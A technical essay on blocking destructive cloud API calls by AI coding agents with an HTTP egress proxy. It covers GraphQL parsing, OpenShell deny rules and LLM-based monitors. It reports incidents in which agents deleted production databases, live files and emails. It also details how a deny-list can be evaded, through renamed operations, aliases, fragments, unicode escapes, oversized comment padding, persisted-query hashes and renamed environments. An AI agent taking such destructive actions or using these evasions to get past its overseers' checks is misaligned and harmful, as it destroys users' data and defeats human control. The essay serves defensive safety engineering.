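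Hermes does not re-sign requests, so a sandbox that uses AWS holds real AWS keys. Hermes warns about this but starts anyway. The same applies to Google Cloud service accounts, where the client uses a key file to obtain temporary tokens.

The proxy can still block signed requests. A signature does not hide a request's contents, so a proxy that decrypts TLS can read `Action=DeleteVolume` in the body and refuse the call. If it allows the call, it can forward the request unchanged, and the signature remains valid. A team using AWS can therefore have a deny-list without credential injection, as long as it accepts that the agent holds a real key and that the protection depends entirely on forcing the agent's traffic through the proxy.

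### Traffic the proxy does not see or cannot read

The proxy doesn't cover **other machines**. Hermes can run an agent's commands in Docker, over SSH (a standard way to control a remote computer), or on several hosted services, but it sets up the proxy only for Docker. Even a well-confined agent can cause another machine to make calls. If the agent pushes a commit through the proxy to a code repository, a deployment server may pick up the commit and call the cloud provider with its own token, without going through the proxy.

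**Direct database connections** do not use HTTP. A program connecting to Postgres sends SQL over Postgres's own protocol, so a proxy can't catch `DROP TABLE` by checking requests against a list of API operations. AgentBouncer's language model receives only the connection's host and port. OpenShell can relay the connection if the team allows that host, but does not inspect its contents. V7 permits only HTTP and HTTPS traffic, so the connection fails.

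**Local files** involve no network traffic at all. An agent can delete every file it has permission to write without sending a single request.

**Tool servers** may call the provider themselves. When an agent uses an MCP server outside the sandbox, it sends the server a tool name and inputs, and the server makes the API call with its own credentials. The proxy can read the agent's message, but a rule against `volumeDelete` won't match a tool with another name. OpenShell can read MCP messages and block tools by name, and Permit controls tools through a separate gateway. Either way, the team needs a second list that names tools instead of API calls. If the server runs inside the sandbox, its API calls go through the proxy like any others.

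### Where the proxy would have stood in reported deletions

The following table applies these limits to six reported cases. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions the first four, and TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports the last two. An HTTP proxy counts as in the path if the destructive command would have passed through it in a form it could read.

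| Incident | How the agent reached the data | HTTP proxy in the path? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025: production database wiped during a code freeze | On Replit's own hosting platform, probably over a database connection | Probably not |
| A request to change one field that ended with 87 tables dropped | A schema tool whose settings pointed at production | No |
| Prisma and Supabase, July 2026: 22 tables reset | A direct database connection | No |
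| Terraform teardown: an AWS database deleted with its snapshots | AWS's API, over HTTPS | Yes, if Terraform ran in the sandbox |
| Local files, September 2026: 48,218 live files deleted | The computer's own file system | No |
| A Meta researcher's Gmail, February 2026: hundreds of emails deleted or archived | A connection to her email account | Yes through Gmail's web API, no through an ordinary mail protocol |

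The six cases in the table are well known and not a representative sample. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, so the proportions in the table mean little. The table does illustrate how ordinary the missed cases are.

In the Supabase case, a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database and let it run commands by itself. Supabase hosts Postgres databases, and Prisma is a tool for managing their structure. To compare two versions of a structure, older releases of Prisma use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that they empty first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July and records that the agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» —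 так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though the developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources.

The same mistake can happen on Railway. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim asked Railway for help after giving Prisma a production address as the shadow database, and believed that Prisma had dropped and recreated every table. The post does not mention an agent, but an agent could run the same command. A proxy that blocks every destructive Railway mutation would not stop it, because the command does not send any of those mutations.

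A firewall outside the sandbox can stop a process from opening a raw connection to a database, even if the process holds the database's credentials. Madden argues that no tool can do this, which is true of Prisma because the process can ignore it. V7's rules would have stopped both database connections without reading their contents, but they would also have kept the agent from working on any remote database. A reasonable compromise is to run a test database inside the sandbox, or to let the agent connect to the staging database's host but not to production.

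The local files need a different kind of protection. The agent was rebuilding a test copy of a project that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location. During the cleanup it followed them into the live project and deleted the files there, along with the Git history that could have restored them. AgentBouncer could in principle have refused those deletions because it checks file operations as well as network requests. A copy of the repository on another machine would have been a simpler remedy.

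The Terraform case is the closest match to PocketOS. Terraform uses the cloud provider's API to create and remove resources to fit a written configuration. To delete a database in RDS, it sends AWS a request whose body contains `Action=DeleteDBInstance`, which a proxy could read and refuse. But a teardown consists of many API calls, and most of them remove servers and network settings that the team could rebuild. A short deny-list would have let those calls through, so the database would have survived but the application would probably still have gone down.

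## How the proxy reads a GraphQL or REST call

After decrypting a request, the proxy has to determine what the request would do. For most REST APIs, the HTTP method and URL are enough. For GraphQL, the proxy has to parse a document in the request body, which several commercial gateways do only partially.

NVIDIA's OpenShell has a published rule language for GraphQL and REST APIs. The software was only at version 0.0.85 in July 2026, so details may change. But the GraphQL rules seem fairly settled, since their fields and defaults were the same in September 2026 as in NVIDIA's documentation from May.

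### The decision, step by step

A proxy can judge a request in eight steps:

1. It looks up the request's host and port in its policy.
2. It finds in the policy which protocol to expect there, REST or GraphQL.
3. For GraphQL, it holds the whole body in memory and forwards nothing yet.
4. It decodes the body and parses the GraphQL document inside.
5. It notes the operation type and every root field. For REST, it notes the method, the path and any parameters in the URL instead.
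6. It checks the allow rules and refuses the request if none of them admits it.
7. It checks the deny rules and refuses the request if any of them matches.
8. It forwards exactly the request it judged.

OpenShell adds two checks to the first step. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the destination and the calling program must match the same policy entry, or OpenShell refuses the connection. The host named inside the request must also match the host that the agent connected to. Without this check, an agent could connect to a permitted host and address its request to a different one on the same servers.

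A host may serve both REST and GraphQL, as GitHub's API does. OpenShell lets a team write one entry for GitHub's REST paths under `/repos/` and another for `/graphql`, each with its own kind of rule.

With a deny-list, the sixth step blocks few calls because the allow rules permit almost every call. OpenShell still requires the team to write allow rules, since a deny rule can only narrow what an allow rule permits.

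*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, recommends freezing the complete representation of a request, authorizing it, then executing that same representation. Suppose a program sends a JSON body with two entries called `query`, the first a harmless read and the second a `volumeDelete`. Some JSON parsers keep the first entry and others keep the last. If the proxy kept the first and the provider's server kept the last, the proxy would approve a read and the server would delete a volume. The proxy can avoid this by refusing bodies with repeated entry names, or by forwarding a new body built from what it parsed.

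The proxy can add the real token after the decision, because the token doesn't change which operation the request performs. OpenShell also lets a team attach filters that run after the rules allow a request, for example to redact secrets. A filter that rewrites the body at this stage should not change the GraphQL document, because OpenShell has already checked the request.

### REST calls: method and path

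The first line of a REST request usually identifies the action by its method and path. agentsh's *Policy Reference*, the manual for a tool that restricts agents' commands and network calls, contains rules that match on these for several well-known services. A POST to `/v1/refunds` issues a refund through the payment company Stripe, and a POST to `/chat.postMessage` posts a message in Slack. Since both use POST, a rule can block one and allow the other based on the path.

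In OpenShell, a rule against deleting volumes on Akamai could look like this:

```
protocol: rest
enforcement: enforce
access: full
deny_rules:
  - method: DELETE
    path: "/*/volumes/*"
```

The first `*` stands for the API's version and the second for the volume's identifier. OpenShell only logs violations by default, so the `enforcement` line is needed to make it block the call.

Wildcards differ between products. In OpenShell, `*` can match slashes, so this rule also covers longer addresses under a volume. In agentsh, `*` is supposed to stop at a slash, but in one of the manual's examples it matches two path segments, `myorg/myrepo`. A team should therefore test each pattern against real addresses, including ones that encode a slash as `%2F`, which a pattern might not recognize. OpenShell rejects encoded slashes unless the team allows them.

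Rule order matters in agentsh, where the first matching rule applies, so a narrow deny rule has no effect if a broad allow rule comes before it. In OpenShell, a deny rule overrides allow rules regardless of their order.

The following table shows which kind of OpenShell rule could match some of the destructive calls described earlier.

| Call | Where the request states the action | OpenShell rule that can match it |
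|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume on Akamai | Method and path | REST |
| Erase rows in Google's Bigtable | `:dropRowRange` at the end of the path | REST |
| Delete a Northflank service and its volumes | Method, path and `delete_child_objects=true` in the URL | REST, with a condition on the URL parameter |
| Delete an EC2 disk with a POST | `Action=DeleteVolume` in a form in the body | None of the standard rules |
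| Delete a volume on Railway | A GraphQL document in the body | GraphQL |

The EC2 row shows a serious gap for teams that use AWS. OpenShell can decrypt the form, but its REST rules match only the method, path and URL parameters. To block `DeleteVolume` and allow `DescribeVolumes`, a team would probably have to write its own filter or choose a proxy with rules for form bodies.

The Northflank rule may also have a hole. If a request repeats a URL parameter, OpenShell requires every value to match the pattern. This is cautious for an allow rule, but a deny rule that worked the same way would miss a request that set `delete_child_objects` to both true and false. NVIDIA illustrates this behaviour with an allow rule and does not state whether it applies to deny rules, so the team should test such a request.

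As the PocketOS request showed, rules based on method and path cannot distinguish between GraphQL operations. agentsh's manual therefore recommends controlling access to the whole host for GraphQL services instead of using its path rules.

### Why the proxy has to parse GraphQL

*What is GraphQL?*, an introduction by the web security company PortSwigger, says that the server handles an operation according to its type and name rather than the address or HTTP method. This is right about the type but misleading about the name, because the client makes up the name.

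The language's specification, from the GraphQL Foundation (2021), defines what a client may write. Byron (2025), in *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification*, introduced a newer edition and put stability first among its priorities, and the features that matter to a proxy work the same way in both. Under either edition, these three requests delete the same volume:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "vol-1") }
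```

```
mutation RenameService {
  result: volumeDelete(volumeId: "vol-1")
}
```

```
mutation RenameService { ...Changes }
fragment Changes on Mutation {
  result: volumeDelete(volumeId: "vol-1")
}
```

The first has the same form as the PocketOS request. It has no operation name, so a rule against an operation named `DeleteVolume` would not have stopped it. In the second, the client has named the operation `RenameService` and used an alias, `result`, to label the outcome in the server's response. In the third, the client has moved the root field into a fragment, a named piece of a document that the server inserts wherever the client refers to it. A proxy has to expand the fragment before it can list the root fields.

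A document can also contain more than one operation. *GraphQL*, an older edition of the specification, already required every operation in such a document to have a name and the request to specify which one to run. A proxy that checked only the first operation could approve a query while the server ran the mutation after it. Checking every operation would be safest, even though only one will run.

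One operation can contain several root fields. The server runs a mutation's root fields one after another, in the order the client wrote them. The specification requires all other fields to be free of side effects, so the proxy needs to check only the root fields if the API follows the specification. Some API developers ignore this requirement and group their mutations under a shared field, as in `volume { delete(id: "vol-1") }`. A rule on root fields would match only `volume`, so it could not block the deletion without blocking everything else in the group.

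It may seem simpler to search the body for the text `volumeDelete`. This would have caught the PocketOS request, but it can miss others. JSON lets a program write any character as a numeric code, so this body contains a valid deletion without containing the word:

```
{"query": "mutation { \u0076olumeDelete(volumeId: \"vol-1\") }"}
```

The server's JSON decoder turns `\u0076` into a "v" before the GraphQL parser runs. An agent is unlikely to write that escape by accident, though some libraries escape characters that don't need it. Compression is a more common problem. If a client compresses its request bodies and the provider accepts them, a proxy that searches the raw body won't find the text.

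A text search also flags harmless requests:

```
# find out whose account volumeDelete would use
query volumeDeleteCheck { me { name email } }
```

This is the harmless `me` query. The word `volumeDelete` appears in a comment, which the server ignores, and in the operation's name. It could also appear in a string, such as a note an agent saves while documenting the incident. A stricter search for `volumeDelete(` would skip this query, but it would still flag a note that quoted the full call and miss a deletion with a space before the bracket.

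Parsing avoids both kinds of error. The client can choose the operation's name, the aliases, the fragments and the layout, but it can't rename the root field, because the server looks that name up in its schema. It also can't move the name into a variable, because GraphQL variables hold only argument values. So if the proxy parses the document correctly, the list of root fields is reliable evidence of what the server will do.

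### OpenShell's GraphQL rules

A GraphQL rule in OpenShell must specify an operation type. It can also specify an operation name and a list of root fields. NVIDIA treats the list differently in allow rules and deny rules:

- An allow rule admits a request only if every root field in the request matches the rule's list.
- A deny rule blocks a request if any root field in the request matches the rule's list.

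In OpenShell, an allow rule must match every field in a request, while a deny rule needs to match only one. For example, a team might allow only `customDomainCreate` and `customDomainDelete`, the Railway mutations for adding and removing a domain. If an allow rule needed only one match, an agent could add `volumeDelete` to a request that removed a domain, and the whole request would pass. If a deny rule had to match every field, an agent could get `volumeDelete` past it by adding a harmless field.

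Microsoft offers a comparable rule in its API gateway, a server that checks requests coming in to a company's own API. An example in its documentation denies the mutation field `deleteUser` to every caller except one IP address. The gateway must read the request, as an egress proxy does, although the traffic runs in the opposite direction.

The operation name adds little to a deny rule and can weaken it. NVIDIA gives an example that blocks mutations whose names match `Admin*`, but an agent could get past this rule by changing or omitting the name. If a rule lists both the root field `volumeDelete` and an operation name, a request apparently has to match both to be blocked, so the agent could get past it by renaming the operation. A deny-list should use the operation type and root fields, without the name.

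Root fields can contain wildcards. `*Delete` would cover every field ending in that word, including ones the provider adds later. Full names are better for a short list, though, because `*Delete` would also block `customDomainDelete`, which PocketOS needed for its domain work, and would miss Railway's `egressGatewayAssociationsClear`.

A team that doesn't want to write allow rules can use one of three access presets. Only the `full` preset includes subscriptions, which PortSwigger lists as a third type of GraphQL operation besides queries and mutations. A subscription lets a server keep sending data to the client.

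| Preset | REST methods it admits | GraphQL operations it admits |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Queries |
| `read-write` | Those three plus POST, PUT and PATCH | Queries and mutations |
| `full` | All | All |

The `read-write` preset gives very different protection under REST and GraphQL. For REST, it doesn't allow the DELETE method, so it blocks Akamai's volume deletion without a deny rule. Like any filter on the HTTP method, it also blocks Google Cloud's recoverable project shutdown and allows Bigtable's permanent row erasure. For GraphQL, it allows every mutation, including Railway's `volumeDelete`, even though someone who has used the preset with a REST API might reasonably expect it to block deletions.

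A team can also choose the wrong protocol. If it labels Railway's host as `rest` and picks `read-write`, OpenShell treats `volumeDelete` as an ordinary POST and allows it. If the team picks `read-only` instead, OpenShell blocks even a request for an email address, because Railway's clients send that by POST too.

### A rule for volumeDelete

A policy entry that lets an agent use Railway's API but not delete volumes could look like this:

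```
network_policies:
  railway_api:
    endpoints:
      - host: backboard.railway.com
        port: 443
        protocol: graphql
        access: read-write
        enforcement: enforce
        deny_rules:
          - fields: [volumeDelete]
            operation_type: mutation
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The last two lines let curl use this entry, and a team would add any other programs the agent needs. The entry has no path, so it applies to every address on the host.

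Suppose the agent is cleaning up an old domain and decides to remove what it believes is the staging volume in the same request:

```
mutation UpdateDomains {
  domain: customDomainDelete(id: "dom-1")
  cleanup: volumeDelete(volumeId: "vol-1")
}
```

OpenShell first matches the host, the port and the program. Since the entry specifies GraphQL, OpenShell holds the request body, which is well within the size limit, and parses the document. It finds one mutation with two root fields, `customDomainDelete` and `volumeDelete`. The operation's name and the labels `domain` and `cleanup` do not affect the decision.

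The `read-write` preset admits mutations, so the request passes the allow stage. OpenShell then applies the deny rule. The type matches and one of the two root fields is on the list, so OpenShell blocks the request and returns HTTP 403 Forbidden with a short JSON description of the violation. Railway never receives the request, so the volume and the old domain both remain.

The proxy refuses the whole request, including the legitimate domain change. If it removed the `volumeDelete` line and forwarded the rest, Railway would run a request that neither the agent nor the team had written. The agent would get a response without the `cleanup` result it asked for, and might treat this as a fault in Railway or assume that the volume was gone.

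Removing a field can also break the request or change its meaning. Programs often pass identifiers as variables declared at the top of the operation. The specification requires an operation to use every variable it declares, so if the proxy removed `volumeDelete` and no other field used the volume's identifier, the server would reject what was left. The meaning can change when a later step depends on the removed one. For example, an agent might delete a volume and then create a replacement with the same role. If only the second step ran, the service could end up with two volumes or point at the empty one.

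Refusing the whole request does little harm by comparison, because nothing has changed on the server and the agent can resend the domain change in its own request. OpenShell treats other protocols the same way. If a program sends a batch of calls to a tool server in one message, a single denied call blocks the entire batch.

Some gateways would get this request wrong. MuleSoft's *GraphQL Access Control Policy* describes rules for another API gateway, and its attribute for root fields contains only the first one. A rule that uses this attribute to block `volumeDelete` would check only `customDomainDelete` and let the request through. The same rule would have blocked the request if the agent had written the two lines in the opposite order. A MuleSoft rule can also examine the document's raw text, but that brings back the problems of text matching.

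### Requests the parser cannot judge

To save bandwidth, some clients send a hash, a short code computed from the GraphQL document's text, instead of the document itself. The server uses the hash to look up the full text, which it stored earlier. Developers call this a persisted query. Crawlee, a web-scraping project, explains that an outsider who sees only the hash can't supply the full text if the server no longer has it and requests it. A proxy has a similar problem, because it can't tell from the hash whether the stored document reads an email address or deletes a volume.

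OpenShell blocks requests that contain only a hash unless the team has registered them. The register lists each known hash with the operation's type and, optionally, its name and root fields, so OpenShell can apply its usual rules to that description. The protection depends on the description being correct, and NVIDIA advises teams to keep blocking these requests unless they maintain a register they trust. MuleSoft's gateway, by contrast, passes persisted queries on without checking them.

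Even where OpenShell allows hashes, an agent can't easily use one to get around the deny-list. To store a `volumeDelete` document on the server, the agent would have to send the full text through the proxy, which would block it. But another program, such as the provider's website, may already have stored a destructive document, so blocking hashes by default is sensible.

Long requests are a second problem, because the proxy has to hold the whole body before it can parse it. OpenShell inspects GraphQL bodies of up to 65,536 bytes (64 KiB) by default, and the team can change the limit. Few infrastructure commands come near that size, and the PocketOS deletion took up around a hundred bytes. But a client can make any request longer by adding comments, which the server ignores. If the proxy forwarded oversized requests unread, a client could get a `volumeDelete` past it by adding 70,000 bytes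 of comments.

NVIDIA's schema specifies the 65,536-byte limit but not what OpenShell does with a longer request. A team can find out by padding a harmless query past the limit and sending it to Railway. If Railway answers, an oversized request can get past the deny-list. A deny-list needs the proxy to reject such requests, as the gateway in Microsoft's example does with those over 100 KB.

Other gateways have narrower parsers. Cloudflare's GraphQL protection, which guards a customer's own API, reads only POST bodies under 20 KB, does not support fragments or documents with several operations, and covers only paths that end in `/graphql`. A proxy with that last limit would never parse a call to Railway's public API, whose path ends in `/graphql/v2`. Cloudflare built the feature to stop unusually large or complex queries. The limits are understandable for that purpose, but they would make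 the feature unsuitable for enforcing a deny-list.

A parser can also fail to read a document at all. One of MuleSoft's policies limits the size and complexity of GraphQL operations, and according to MuleSoft, it lets through queries it can't parse so that the server or another policy can handle them. This is reasonable when the server behind the gateway will reject bad syntax. It is dangerous with a deny-list, because the provider's parser may accept a document that the proxy's parser couldn't read, so the proxy should refuse anything it can't parse.

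A client can also send GraphQL operations over a WebSocket, a connection that starts as an HTTP request and then stays open for messages in both directions. A proxy that checks only the opening request would miss these operations. OpenShell can apply its GraphQL rules to the messages if the team configures the destination for it. If the agent doesn't need WebSockets, blocking them is simpler.

### Naming actions instead of requests

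OpenShell's rules describe requests, so whoever writes the deny-list has to know that `volumeDelete` on Railway and a DELETE to `/volumes/` on Akamai do the same thing. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer that gives requests readable names. The researchers built ceLLMate for agents that click and type in a web browser as a person would.

Such an agent is hard to restrict by its clicks, because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on what the page shows. Blocking a page's address doesn't work well either. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from going directly to a site, it searched for the site and clicked on the result. Almost everything that changes data on a website ends in an HTTP request to the site's server, so ceLLMate uses a Chrome extension to check requests instead.

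ceLLMate interprets requests using an "agent sitemap." Each entry maps an HTTP method, a URL pattern and sometimes a request body to a named action. On Amazon's shopping site, for example, a POST to the checkout URL means `PlaceOrder`. Policies allow or deny actions by name, or allow them under a condition, such as a maximum price of $50. ceLLMate can also count requests, because an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise check out two carts of $49 each.

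OpenShell's GraphQL rules can't examine a field's arguments, so they can't block `environmentDelete` for production while allowing it for a preview environment. An egress proxy could make this distinction if its rules compared the environment's identifier with a list of protected ones.

ceLLMate doesn't expect the user to write policies. The website's developers, or a trusted third party, write the sitemap and a set of policies, and a language model selects the ones that a task needs. The user then confirms the selection. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 tasks from shopping, travel and software-hosting sites. The models chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. They were less reliable at also filling in conditions such as price limits. On the 32 shopping tasks with conditions, they got everything right in 81% to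 97% of cases.

The test of blocking was smaller. It used two ordinary tasks on GitLab, a site that hosts software projects: commenting on an issue and upvoting one. For these tasks, ceLLMate allowed the agent only to read and write issues. Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted an attacker's goals, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's access key, instead of trying to trick an agent into doing so. ceLLMate blocked all 12.

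The ceLLMate test is good evidence that a filter on HTTP requests can stop an agent that an attacker fully controls, at least when the policy excludes the harmful action. It is weaker evidence for a deny-list, which lets through everything it doesn't name, because ceLLMate allowed only the few actions each task needed. The scripts also attempted only actions that the policy excluded, and Meng and colleagues note that ceLLMate can't prevent misuse of a permitted action. They did not measure how often it would interrupt legitimate work across a range of sites.

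ceLLMate's checks slowed a series of 11 page loads on GitLab by about 7% to 15%. The series took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries. Meng and colleagues expect the delay to go unnoticed, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for its language model. A deny-list with five entries should add less delay, although a proxy must also decrypt and re-encrypt each request.

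The main difficulty is keeping the sitemap complete. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 of GitLab's project operations, and they acknowledge that where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user is no better protected than without ceLLMate. A deny-list has the same weakness but needs far fewer entries, because it describes only the destructive calls. ceLLMate also wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because its extension can inspect only what the browser sends, and the PocketOS agent used curl.

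## When the deny-list blocks legitimate work

A proxy will sometimes block calls that the team wanted to allow. These false positives come from parsing errors or from context errors, which can occur even when the proxy reads the request correctly. Each type needs a different remedy.

A parsing error occurs when the rule matches the wrong call. For example, a text search for `volumeDelete` can block a harmless query that contains the string. Using a proper parser and matching full field names eliminates these errors.

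In a context error, the proxy correctly identifies an operation but blocks a legitimate use of it, such as removing a preview environment with `environmentDelete`. A better parser can't help, because only the environment's identifier distinguishes this call from one that deletes the production environment.

Context errors can persist even when a system reads every call correctly. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists the causes of 22 false alarms raised by a system that checks agents' actions against written rules, and misread calls aren't among them. In 15 of the runs, the user had approved a recipient only in ordinary prose, which the system's allow-list didn't use. In the other seven, the policy was ambiguous. For example, a rule aimed at agents stuck in a loop required them to stop after more than three identical calls, but the system counted every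 identical request.

### Forty preview environments a day

Suppose an agent behind the proxy runs a team's continuous integration (CI) jobs, which build and test each proposed change. The jobs also create a preview environment for every pull request and delete it afterwards, so the agent deletes 40 environments a day, or 14,600 a year. Suppose also that once a year the agent sends the same delete mutation with the production environment's identifier.

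| Rule for `environmentDelete` | Preview deletions blocked per year | The production deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | Goes through |
| Block every call | 14,600 | Blocked |
| Block calls that target production | 0 | Blocked |
| The same, but one check in 1,000 fails and the proxy then blocks the call | About 15 | Blocked |

With the plain rule, 14,600 of the 14,601 blocks are mistakes. The team would probably switch the rule off within a day, and then nothing would stop the production deletion. A rule limited to production objects blocks that deletion and allows the cleanup.

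The example also shows that a single false-positive rate for all traffic can hide the complete failure of one job. If the agent sends 2,000 API calls a day, the plain rule blocks only 2% of its legitimate calls, but it blocks every preview deletion, so the agent can't do that job at all.

Arthur, the practitioner who proposed the proxy as a stopgap, argued in the comments on *How Cursor with Claude Opus Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* that each mutation has its own false-positive rate, so a team should decide separately whether to block each one. He gave no figures, and no published false-positive rate seems to exist for either a single destructive mutation or a whole deny-list of them.

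A team can make a first estimate of how often the deny-list will interfere with legitimate work by searching its scripts and CI jobs for the listed mutations. If nothing it runs calls `volumeDelete`, blocking that mutation will rarely cause problems. Once the rule is running, block rates only point to cases worth investigating, according to *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' interactions. To get a false-positive rate, somebody has to label a sample of the calls as legitimate or not.

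### Finding out what a call would delete

To limit a rule to production, the proxy has to work out which environment each request affects. This is easy for `environmentDelete` because the request contains the environment's identifier, which the proxy can compare with a list of production environments. The list should use identifiers, not names, because an agent that can rename environments could otherwise rename production to "preview-12" to get past the rule.

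A `volumeDelete` request contains only the volume's identifier, so the proxy has to ask the provider where the volume belongs. Railway's API can list a project's volumes and return the details of a "volume instance", which is a volume in a specific environment. A check could go like this:

1. The proxy parses the request and finds `volumeDelete` among its root fields.
2. It reads the volume's identifier. If the program passed the identifier as a variable, the proxy takes the value from the variables sent with the document.
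3. It sends its own query to Railway for the volume's instances and their environments.
4. It compares those environments with the team's list of production environments.
5. It forwards the request only if the answer shows that no instance is in production.

If a request deletes several volumes, the proxy has to check each one. A team using OpenShell would need its own filter for this, since the standard GraphQL rules ignore arguments.

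It is also safer for the proxy to read a volume's environment directly from the volume instance than to look it up through the service. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer describes moving a Postgres database to another region and then deleting the old service. The old volume remained, but its instance no longer had a service identifier. A proxy that looked up the environment through the service would not find it, even though the volume might hold the last copy of the old data.

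The proxy needs a credential for these queries, ideally a read-only one. But even Railway's narrowest API tokens can delete volumes, according to The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*. The credential therefore has to stay outside the sandbox, and the proxy should use it only for a few queries that the agent can't alter.

The proxy should not rely on the agent to say whether a target is a preview, for instance through a header the agent adds. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, in which a record changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. One safeguard compared the record's current version number with the number the model wrote in its request. Models sometimes wrote a number other than the one they had read, and it happened to match the current version, so the safeguard let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions. When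 the surrounding software kept track of the version number instead, the safeguard let through no unsafe changes.

The proxy could save time by caching each answer about whether a resource is in production, but cached answers go out of date. An old answer causes an unnecessary block if a volume has since left production, and lets the agent delete production data if a preview has since become production. The proxy can therefore keep "production" answers for a long time, but should discard "not production" answers quickly or not store them at all. At 40 deletions a day, making a fresh query each time takes almost no time.

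Even a recent check can be out of date by the time the deletion runs. When Zheng and colleagues timed a competing change to fall between a check and the write that followed, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. This is a worst case, since the gap usually lasts a fraction of a second and few teams turn previews into production. The reliable fix is for the provider to check the condition as it carries out the deletion, which a proxy can't do for it.

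In the same experiments, Zheng and colleagues made harmless changes to records, such as an audit update, and counted how often each safeguard blocked an action that was still safe. A safeguard that reacted to any change in the system blocked all of these actions, and one that reacted to any change in the relevant record blocked 80%. A safeguard that checked only the conditions that made the action safe blocked none. This suggests that a deny-list proxy should check whether the volume is in production and ignore whether someone has renamed it since. The narrow safeguard also missed all five dangers that its conditions didn't cover, so a team has to include every condition that matters.

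If Railway's API doesn't respond to the proxy's query, the proxy has to block or allow the deletion without knowing its target. Blocking is better for operations on the deny-list. When the API is down, the deletion would probably fail anyway, and deleting a preview environment can wait a few minutes. The proxy should also block the deletion if Railway can't find the volume, because a missing record doesn't show that the volume is safe to delete.

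These queries remove most context errors. Some remain because the proxy can look up where an object is, but not whether anyone still needs it. A team that moves its production database to a new volume will eventually want to delete the old one, and the proxy will block the call because the old volume is still in the production environment. The proxy can also make the opposite mistake and allow a call that deletes the only copy of something valuable because that copy is in staging.

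### Fixed rules or a language model

A language model could use more than an object's location to decide whether to block a call. If its input included the user's request to remove the old volume after a migration, it could allow the deletion. Several research systems use models this way, and AgentBouncer is one of the most thoroughly evaluated.

AgentBouncer has 60 fixed allow rules that settle most of what the agent's programs try to do, and it stores earlier decisions. A language model judges the rest. It refuses unsafe actions even if they seem necessary, and it requires more certainty that an action is safe when the action looks less necessary. On average, the model made only 7.8 of about 28,000 decisions per task.

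Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four delivery methods, such as a misleading instruction or a tool with hidden behaviour, to create 340 test attacks. They also ran 85 programming tasks with no attack and compared AgentBouncer with hand-written rules from another system, AgentSpec.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tool calls that failed because of the defence | Tasks completed without an attack |
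|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.41% | None | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec's hand-written rules | 28.82% | 25.87% | 63.53% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 0.25% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer without its language model | 0% | 13.91% | 8.24% |

Neither set of fixed rules in the table resembles a short deny-list, so the table is weaker evidence against deny-lists than it looks. AgentSpec's failures came mainly from one rule that blocked every command containing `python`, which programming agents use constantly. A narrower pattern would have avoided many of these blocks. Joos and Pradel also had to translate AgentSpec's rules from Python to shell commands, which may have made some of them fit less well. Without its model, AgentBouncer blocked everything that its fixed rules didn't allow, so it worked as an allow-list and stopped the agent from saving its changes.

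The 0.25% figure doesn't apply to a deny-list either. AgentBouncer wrongly refused something in 3.42% of legitimate tool calls, but most of those calls still worked. For example, listing a folder often involves opening a file of user names, and if AgentBouncer blocks access to that file, the program shows user numbers instead. An API call to delete an environment has no such fallback, so if it is blocked, the deletion fails. The attacks also targeted development environments, with goals such as deleting system files or stealing credentials. Joos and Pradel did not test deletions through a cloud provider's API.

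More evidence on accidental damage comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a language model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those the user hasn't authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls, and a slower second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For instance, a user who said "Clean up the PR" had not authorised the agent to overwrite the repository's history.

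A miss rate of about one in six may be acceptable for someone who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, which is the comparison Anthropic recommends. It is too high for an irreversible operation. A fixed rule against `volumeDelete` blocks the call whether or not the user consented, so it can't let one through by misjudging consent.

The information a model is given may matter more than its reasoning. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested several filters on 24 actions that were correct in their circumstances. A language model given only the action wrongly flagged six of them. When the same model was also given the state of the system, it flagged none. A simple pattern filter also flagged none. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model would also need to be told which environment an identifier belongs to, so a team using one would still have to set up the lookup.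 According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the model is now given a repository's current status before it judges a command that could discard unsaved work.

Models can also be inconsistent. *Parallax* (2026), which describes another layered defence, reports a test in which the default settings blocked none of 50 legitimate development actions and the strictest settings blocked 18. The fixed rules caused none of these blocks, and some of the model's blocks might not recur in a second run. A developer can work around a rule that always refuses the same call, but an intermittent refusal is hard to diagnose.

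Other designs combine the two approaches. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses 170 fixed rules and consults a model only when a case is ambiguous. It reached the right verdict in 95% of 300 scenarios, though its developers wrote the scenarios. In *Sapien* (2026), a model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, and ordinary code then enforces it. Such a policy could permit `environmentDelete` when the task is cleaning up previews but not when it is editing domains.

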